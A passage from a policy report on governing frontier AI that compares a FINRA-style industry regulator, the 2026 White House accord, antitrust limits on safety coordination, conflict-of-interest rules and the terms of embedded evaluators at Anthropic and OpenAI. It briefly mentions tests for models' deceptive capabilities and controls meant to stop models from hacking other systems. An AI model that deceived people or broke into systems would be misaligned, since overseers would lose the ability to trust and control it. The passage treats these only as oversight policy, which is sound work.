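Taxpayers bear a little of the cost, because donors to the Partnership can deduct their gifts and public agencies may pay dues to MLCommons. Companies and philanthropists cover nearly all the rest. MLCommons had revenue of $7.8 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*. Together with the latest figures for the Forum and the Partnership, and the $7.2 million in Platinum and new Gold dues at the Agentic AI Foundation, that comes to about $27 million a year, roughly two to three times the budget of the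 American testing centre. The Forum's revenue is small enough that Congress could replace all of it with less than a third of the $10 million it gives the centre each year.

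## Could the AI industry regulate itself under public supervision?

American stockbrokers have regulated themselves under public supervision since 1939, so the arrangement is possible. Their organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and can overturn the punishments. In the summer of 2026 both the Trump administration and the head of Google DeepMind considered copying this model for frontier AI. The version that AI companies were still pursuing that autumn had no equivalent of the SEC.

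### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit company. A 1938 law let associations of brokers register with the SEC, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), did so in 1939. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's members.

Brokers did not have to join at first, but most did to get the discounts that members gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public now has to belong, a total of more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people. Individual brokers must pass exams and register, and FINRA can bar them from the industry.

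FINRA's members pay fees that depend mainly on their income, staff and trading, and its revenue exceeds $1 billion a year. Fines totaled about $88 million in 2023, and FINRA's policy is to ignore them when it sets employees' pay, so that employees don't profit from finding offences. Because thousands of firms pay fees, few could damage the budget by leaving, and a firm that left would have to stop trading for the public.

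Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors in separate votes for small, medium and large firms, so the largest firms can't take every seat. The board appoints the public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to a broker. The SEC oversees FINRA but appoints none of its governors.

FINRA must send almost every new rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves it if it is consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. When FINRA's staff accuse a member of an offence, a FINRA hearing officer and two panellists, usually from the industry, decide the case. The member can appeal to a council whose members mostly come from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

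In a 2024 case involving the firm Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court in Washington strengthened the SEC's role by holding that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a firm that has already closed gains little from a successful appeal. An AI body with the power to block releases could face the same objection.

### How well it has worked

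For years the NASD let its members cheat the public. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of prices on Nasdaq, the stock market the NASD owned and regulated. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but they almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more.

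The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. The NASD separated its regulatory work from the market and gave people from outside the industry at least half of its board seats. Public supervision led to reform, but only after two academics noticed the pattern in price data that anyone could study. Little comparable data exists on how AI companies test their models.

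FINRA also missed one of the largest frauds of the 2000s, Allen Stanford's $7 billion Ponzi scheme. A committee that FINRA set up found in 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted whether they had authority over Stanford's offshore certificates of deposit. The SEC had suspected Stanford for even longer, so this failure doesn't show that a government agency would have done better.

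Research on individual brokers is also mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry within a year. The economists could measure this because FINRA publishes brokers' records, but FINRA also let brokers have complaints erased fairly easily until the SEC approved stricter rules in 2023.

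The best evidence in FINRA's favour is how often it inspects. In the mid-2010s, FINRA and the SEC examined about half of all brokers each year, while the SEC, working alone on a budget set by Congress, examined about a tenth of investment advisers. An industry-funded body can afford many more inspectors, which is attractive for AI because the American testing centre is so small. This evidence doesn't compare similar brokers under FINRA and under a government regulator, so it can't show which is better overall.

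### The plans of July 2026

The first American plan followed a dispute between the government and two AI companies. In June, Anthropic temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of export controls, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. The next month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

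The plan would have given Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. This could have been its most useful feature, because banks, like the boiler insurers, have a reason to want strict rules. It was still unclear how the regulator would raise money, what tests it would run and what the SEC would do. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it.

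Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal on 14 July. Independent technical experts would review models for a standards body that the federal government oversaw and industry mostly funded. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

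The brokers' history suggests that the move from voluntary to compulsory can take a long time, as it took Congress 44 years. The brokers' association also offered discounts, which made staying out expensive from the start. Hassabis's body would need some other way to attract a reluctant developer.

### A standards body without the government

The government's version stalled in the summer when, Stan reports, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarizes the original reporting by The Information. According to the article, public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had stopped the draft. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

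The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, and the plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI followed later that month.

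The companies were considering leaders from both parties and from the industry. 李 lists Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI; and the investor David Friedberg. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

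Christiano's candidacy shows how hard it is to find a neutral expert in this field. By then he was advising the US testing centre and sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls one of the companies the body would regulate. FINRA's rules on public governors would probably exclude someone with a comparable tie to a broker.

The planned body would also decide which models count as frontier models, and so which developers must follow its rules. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, were not expected to face the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or add to the government centre's tests.

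### The White House accord and the task force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, because both reports describe a four-part text about internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight, signed by the same six companies after the same meeting.

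In the one-page accord, companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models act as intended), and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders assess these controls, and an independent board-level committee reviews internal reports on them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

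Zuckerberg and Huang, who had reportedly helped to stop the executive order, both accepted this agreement, which suggests that it required little of them. Its supporters disagreed about what should come next. Zuckerberg and Amodei each described it as a start, and the text allows for future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

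Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. Clayton supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

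The task force soon took a firmer tone than the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October it had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days run from then, they end in February 2027. But without a law, a president can't give a task force the power to fine companies or license their models. It would have to rely on the powers of existing agencies or recommend new ones.

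Congress had not passed such a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the September meeting that technological change had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. As of early December, the companies did not appear to have published a charter or membership rules for the Standards Authority, or announced its board.

### FINRA and the plans compared

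| | FINRA | Treasury-backed plan | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | Member firms elect some governors; the board appoints others | Open | Open; independent experts would review models | Open; a working group is considering leaders | No joint board; company boards provide oversight |
| Who approves the rules | SEC | Open; the regulator would report to the SEC | Open; the federal government would oversee the body | No public authority | Nobody; each company designs its own controls |
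| Is membership compulsory? | Yes, by law | Open | Not at first | No law requires it | No |
| Who can punish | FINRA and the SEC | Open | Open | Open | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| Who hears appeals | FINRA's council, the SEC, then federal courts | Open | Open | Open | Nobody |

So far, most of these plans have little in common with FINRA beyond the idea of an industry-funded body. The Treasury-backed plan and Hassabis's came closest because each included a public supervisor. The accord hardly resembles FINRA. It has no common rules detailed enough for one company to accuse another of breaking them, so it is difficult to see how the companies would police each other.

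Even a faithful copy of FINRA for the AI industry would lack a statute against which its supervisor could judge its rules, because no general federal law sets how safe a frontier model must be. The SEC can judge FINRA's rules against the securities laws, which Congress passed before brokers began to regulate themselves. If the SEC received a proposed rule on testing AI models for biological weapons risks, it would have no legal standard to apply and few staff who understood the subject, so its supervision could easily become a formality.

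A self-regulatory body with few members also depends more on each one. Each broker pays a small part of FINRA's budget, but if three AI companies each paid a third of a $150 million budget, any of them could cripple the body by leaving. Compulsory fees would solve much of this problem, but only a law could impose them.

Fines would also have less effect. FINRA's largest fine, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, would be about 0.004% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. Brokers fear expulsion most, and the equivalent in AI would be a ban on releasing a model. A private body couldn't impose such a ban on a company that had declined to join.

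### The dispute over the design

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July article from the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts the FINRA model as reasonable but argues that everything depends on the details. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote it with Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, and Kat Duffy, who works on technology policy. They compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose debt they rated. Those agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

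They are not fully reassured by a majority of public governors. Public members can acquire conflicts of interest while they serve, so a board may drift from the public's priorities even if its formal composition stays the same. They also point out that FINRA inspections have never produced national security secrets, whereas a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and the intelligence agencies might come to control it.

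Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would start by separating three jobs. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons. Evaluation would be separate from both, in structure and funding. This division is sensible because a small change to the definition of "safe" could save a developer more money than a similar change elsewhere. Companies would still have some influence, since they dominate MLCommons and whoever builds the testing tools affects what evaluators can measure.

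They also want guaranteed access to models, which companies now grant one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. They warn that a certificate may mean little if the system changes the next day. A government regulator would face this last problem equally.

After the accord, Nguyen still thought that self-regulation could be effective. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argued that it would need collaboration with the government and other affected groups. Londoño (2026) was more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he called the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

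Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This description is fair, since a company could choose easy controls, hire an auditor to confirm that it had followed them, and keep its promise in full. The objection would be weaker against a body whose rules needed a public authority's approval.

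Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further, telling NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Liability has an advantage over all the plans because an injured person can go to court without asking an industry body to act. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, too late to prevent the catastrophes that worry many of the companies' own researchers.

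Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused his leading American competitors of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, but so do the companies he criticised. A rule that required months of expensive tests could improve safety and also favour firms that can afford them.

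### When rivals agree on safety

Competition law makes it risky for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to write rules together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, without considering their benefits. They usually judge joint technical standards more leniently, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

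Safety agreements can fall on either side of this line. Suppose three developers agree to run the same test of whether their models help people make biological weapons, and to publish the results. Customers learn more, and each company still decides when to release its model. If they instead agree not to release a more capable model for six months, they limit what customers can buy, and a court could treat the pause as a cut in output. An agreement to hold back only models that fail the test lies in between.

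A good motive is a weak defence for an industry rule that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already chosen competition and the society could not overrule that choice.

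An industry body is easier to defend against competition lawsuits if a public agency supervises it. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to him without giving a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that order. In 1975 the Court held that investors could not use competition law to challenge the exchange's fixed commissions, largely because the SEC actively supervised them. The AI companies left the government out of their plan, which may have made it easier to launch but harder to defend in court.

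In 2004 Congress gave standards organisations some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh the benefits of their work, and organisations that notify the authorities in advance no longer face triple damages. But the law covers only organisations with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. A body run by three developers would struggle to meet the balance requirement, and even a balanced one would need to guard against the kind of packed vote that led to *Allied Tube*.

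On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in *Buist v. Anthropic*. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had called for a slowdown six days earlier, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had backed him. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

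The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, it isn't enough that competitors acted alike, and several executives may praise the same idea without promising each other anything. The private talks about a standards body might help the subscribers, but a discussion about standards is not an agreement to slow down. It would also be hard to show that customers had already been harmed. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, a commentary Hetzscholdt (2026) wrote with ChatGPT, identifies this as the weakest part of the case.

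For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked specialists about firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of those who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption for safety cooperation but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room than the debate over an exemption suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department to review a plan and state whether it intends to sue, although a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing.

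Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Whatever the motive, an exemption without a public supervisor would be a bad idea because it would remove one of the few legal checks on a body controlled by a handful of companies. If Congress granted one, it could reasonably ask for powers like the SEC's in return.

### Licensed private verifiers

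Some American proposals would replace a single self-regulatory body with several competing ones. A government would license private organisations to assess AI companies, and each company would choose its assessor. This is close to the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would also reward companies that volunteer by protecting them from some lawsuits when customers misuse their models.

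California considered the idea in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general license what it called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, and the attorney general could have revoked the licence of any organisation that did its job badly or lost its independence. In the bill's early form, a developer certified by one of these organisations would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

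The main attraction of the defence was that it would have given developers a reason to join without forcing them to, which the Standards Authority currently lacks. The main danger was that injured people might have lost their case because a private organisation had made a mistake. If the state offers more generous legal protection, it needs to know more about the quality of the certificates.

Competition between verifiers could encourage them to develop better and cheaper tests, whereas FINRA's members can't take their business elsewhere if it is slow or incompetent. But a developer that expects to fail a strict verifier's test can go to a lenient one, and verifiers have a reason to be lenient because developers pay their fees. To detect this, the attorney general would have had to compare the verifiers' results, perhaps by retesting some models, and would have needed many of the same scarce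 specialists as a regulator.

The California Senate's Appropriations Committee held the bill in committee in May 2025. That September the state adopted SB 53, which does not require developers to hire a licensed verifier. The idea of licensed verifiers returned in the draft federal Great American AI Act. As the licensing authority, the government's testing centre would have to judge private auditors' work as well as test models, which would be difficult on its current budget.

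## Which conflict-of-interest and funding rules protect independence?

The best-tested way to protect an evaluator's independence is to stop the company under evaluation from choosing and paying the evaluator. Disclosure rules are much cheaper and make other safeguards possible, but there is little evidence that they change decisions on their own. The rules in force differ mainly in who can see a disclosed conflict of interest and what happens after it is disclosed.

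| Rule | What people must reveal | Who sees it | Can a conflict exclude someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC code of conduct | No employer; the internal platform shows only the national body that appointed them | Committee members and a few officials | No |
| ISO code of ethics and conduct | Actual and potential conflicts | The committee | Not automatically |
| IEEE affiliation rule | Employer and anyone else who funds their participation | Other participants, and often the public through minutes | No, but hiding an affiliation can |
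| ANSI balance requirement | The type of interest they represent | The standards developer and ANSI | No; the developer must recruit other people |
| US federal ethics law | Financial interests and outside posts, for many officials | Ethics officials; the public can request senior officials' reports | Yes, from particular matters |
| European Commission expert-group rules | Personal interests, or the organisation they represent | The public, through a register | Yes, if they sit as independent individuals |

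### Naming the employer and the client

CEN and CENELEC present their code of conduct at the start of every meeting. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the code asks participants to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use information that isn't in the official minutes, unless they have consent. Many organisations have a similar rule so that people can speak frankly.

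Under this rule, an expert can still name her own employer, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a list of everyone who agreed to be on it. But someone who notices that one company's employees are representing several countries can't freely tell outsiders which company it is.

IEEE requires participants to disclose their affiliations, which it defines as their employer and anyone else who has directly or indirectly supported their participation. A self-employed consultant therefore has to name any client who is paying her to attend. Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to require the same disclosure.

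People can break such a rule. In 2006 IEEE suspended its 802.20 working group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband, after complaints that one side dominated it and that it lacked transparency. The chair had worked as a consultant for Qualcomm, which had a large stake in the draft. IEEE replaced the group's officers, and in 2007 it gave each company one vote instead of letting its employees vote separately. This is fairly good evidence that knowing people's affiliations can lead to changes, because IEEE could not have counted votes by company without knowing who worked for whom.

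Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked advisers to help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, and about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the difference. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning. On a standards committee, unlike in this experiment, rivals can challenge biased advice, but a committee short of experts may have nobody able to do so.

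### Would expert-group rules exclude AI companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory modelled its demands for openness about employers and clients on the European Commission's rules for its expert groups, which advise it on laws and policies. The Commission answered that these rules were unsuitable for JTC 21. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission said that applying this rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. It added that someone would have to assess how publishing the members' names or documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

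The European Commission's 2016 decision on expert groups weakens the objection that conflict-of-interest rules drive away expertise, because it sets different rules for different kinds of members. People appointed as independent individuals must act in the public interest and declare their personal interests. Members who openly represent a company, an association or an interest shared by several organisations must join the EU's Transparency Register, but they don't have to claim to be neutral. Employees of Google, IBM and SAP, for example, sat on the Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in 2019.

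The Commission has a better argument if it is talking about copying the rules literally. CEN's working-group experts serve "in a personal capacity", so the stricter rule would seem to apply to all of them. The obvious solution is to let an expert whose employer sells AI systems register as a representative of that employer. This would describe her position more honestly and let her stay in the working group.

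Requiring disclosure without excluding anyone therefore answers the objection about expertise, but some practical problems remain. Consultants may have promised their clients confidentiality, and a few might leave rather than name those clients. CEN and CENELEC would also need a legal basis under data protection law to publish personal details. They could reduce both problems by naming only convenors, editors and heads of delegation, and publishing totals by type of employer for everyone else.

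They could also add a limited form of recusal, in which a person with a conflict stays out of a decision. Under the rules on the *Governance* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, staff with a moderate conflict stay out of the decision but may offer their views, while those with a strong conflict must not offer opinions either. Under the milder rule, a Microsoft employee could explain a test method to JTC 21's working group and leave others to decide whether to adopt Microsoft's wording. But if three of the five people writing a standard have a conflict, the group may not have enough people left to decide anything.

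Public registers don't stop industry members from pressing their case. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the Commission's AI group, helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote in 2019 that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase, and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. Anyone could look up the group's members and judge his complaint, which is harder to do with complaints about JTC 21.

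The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without requiring any of these changes.

### Applying an American balance rule to JTC 21

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write American standards and requires them to seek a balance between interests, usually at least producers, users and people with a general interest. Its traditional guideline is that no single interest should make up more than a third of the group that votes on a safety standard, or more than half of the group for other standards.

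The one-third guideline would limit each interest to 47 of the 143 JTC 21 members whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified. The result of this test depends heavily on whether consultants count as industry.

| | Companies and consultancies together | Companies alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 54 |
| Share of the 143 | 55% | 38% |
| Excess over the limit of 47 | 31 | 7 |
| Other people needed to restore balance | 91 | 19 |

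JTC 21 fails the test for safety standards whether or not consultancies count as industry, but it exceeds the looser limit of one half only if they do.

Even the smaller excess could disappear. ANSI separates companies that sell a product from those that use it, and the campaigners' list does not. If seven of the 54 company employees worked for banks, hospitals or other buyers of AI, the sellers would have 47 people, exactly at the limit. The list also missed many people, since the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, companies could have had anything from 27% to 56% of them, depending on who the other 57 were. (This assumes that the 29 people on the list with no stated affiliation did not work for companies.)

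The exercise also can't measure how much power companies have. ANSI's guideline covers the people who vote on a standard, but in JTC 21 national delegations vote. Even a balanced committee could leave all the drafting to three companies.

Balanced membership costs more than disclosure because somebody has to pay the extra participants. At an illustrative €80,000 a year each, 19 full-time experts would cost about €1.5 million and 91 would cost about €7.3 million. ANSI requires a standards developer whose group lacks balance to try to recruit other people, but not to expel surplus company employees. If nobody suitable comes forward, the work can continue.

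There is little direct evidence that balance changes what committees decide. The vote on plastic conduit that led to *Allied Tube* shows how balance can fail. The specialist panel was fairly balanced, but the steel companies packed the meeting where the final vote took place. A balance rule should therefore apply at every stage where people can change or reject the text.

### When officials must step aside

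US federal ethics law is stricter than any of the standards bodies' rules, because breaking its main provision is a crime. Federal employees may not work on a particular matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an organisation they are negotiating a job with. A tester at the US centre with a substantial shareholding in an AI company would have to sell the shares, get a waiver or stay out of that company's evaluations.

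Under a separate rule, officials should normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it. The rule applies if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. Collin Burns, who came to the centre from Anthropic in April 2026, would probably have needed permission to supervise tests of Anthropic's models. He could still have worked on general guidance for the whole industry, provided he had no financial interest in the result. The government could therefore have managed his conflict of interest without removing him, although recusal is awkward when the former employer makes some of the most important models to test.

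The law has gaps. Guest researchers who remain on a company's payroll are generally not federal employees, so the criminal rule does not cover them. Officials can also leave to join a company they have tested, although the law permanently bars them from representing it to the government on a specific matter they handled. An official who hopes for a job at a company next year but has not started negotiating may already be inclined to avoid a quarrel with it.

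Enforcement depends heavily on people reporting their interests and ethics officials acting on the reports. *The Wall Street Journal* found in 2022 that more than 2,600 federal officials had disclosed investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies. Many of these holdings were legal, partly because conflict-of-interest law applies only to matters an official personally works on.

A study of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs offers evidence on whether recusal changes decisions. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of the people involved stepped aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made some votes closer but would not have reversed the majority on any product.

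In a larger study of 15 years of FDA committee votes, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) found a clearer bias in individual votes. Members with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review supported it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This suggests that an AI evaluator who depends on one developer needs closer oversight than one who works with several. But ties to several developers won't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for cheap tests.

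### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators work inside their companies. Outsiders had previously tested models mostly remotely. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised access comparable to an employee's, but the two companies' terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Length or staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
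| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | At first, models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Internal tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |
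| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

METR has the strictest funding rules. It says on its website that it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It still raised commitments of about $71 million from other donors in six months, according to an August 2026 update. But the companies give it extensive free use of their models, and it could hardly do its work without their cooperation.

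METR is independent of AI companies, but it also has a conflict of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of its funders, has asked it to review the institute's own records of the Mythos 5 incident. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

Anthropic has a less independent arrangement with its evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

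Even when a client provides little of a large firm's revenue, it can matter a great deal to the partners who manage the account, which can threaten the firm's independence. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, which was only about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue.

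Goodfire has a different potential conflict. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That work may be useful, but an organisation hired to help improve a model shouldn't be the main judge of whether the model is safe.

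### Who controls the evidence?

The terms of access limit what evaluators can learn. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage engineers from reporting problems privately. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

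Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

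Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but its right to redact them is still powerful. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

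That is a legitimate reason, and publishing the evidence might have made the race between developers worse. But readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check most of the evidence behind it. Redactions can be much less serious. Sato, a member of METR's staff, said that those in its earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5 mostly concerned extra details and longer extracts, and did not affect the conclusions or tone.

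The right to publish led to a public disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with a veto could have kept that assessment from readers. The disagreement is evidence that METR can contradict Anthropic, but not that Anthropic changed a decision as a result.

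Deep access also creates a security risk, because each evaluator becomes another target for people who want a developer's secrets. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, but METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

### Taking payment out of the company's hands

The history of American accounting shows the risk of voluntary funding. Before 2002, the profession paid for its own watchdog, the Public Oversight Board. When the board planned to examine whether large audit firms were independent of their clients, the profession's main association cut off money for the review. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and gave it compulsory funding.

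The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers have to pay its annual levy, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its money. Larger companies generally pay more. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025.

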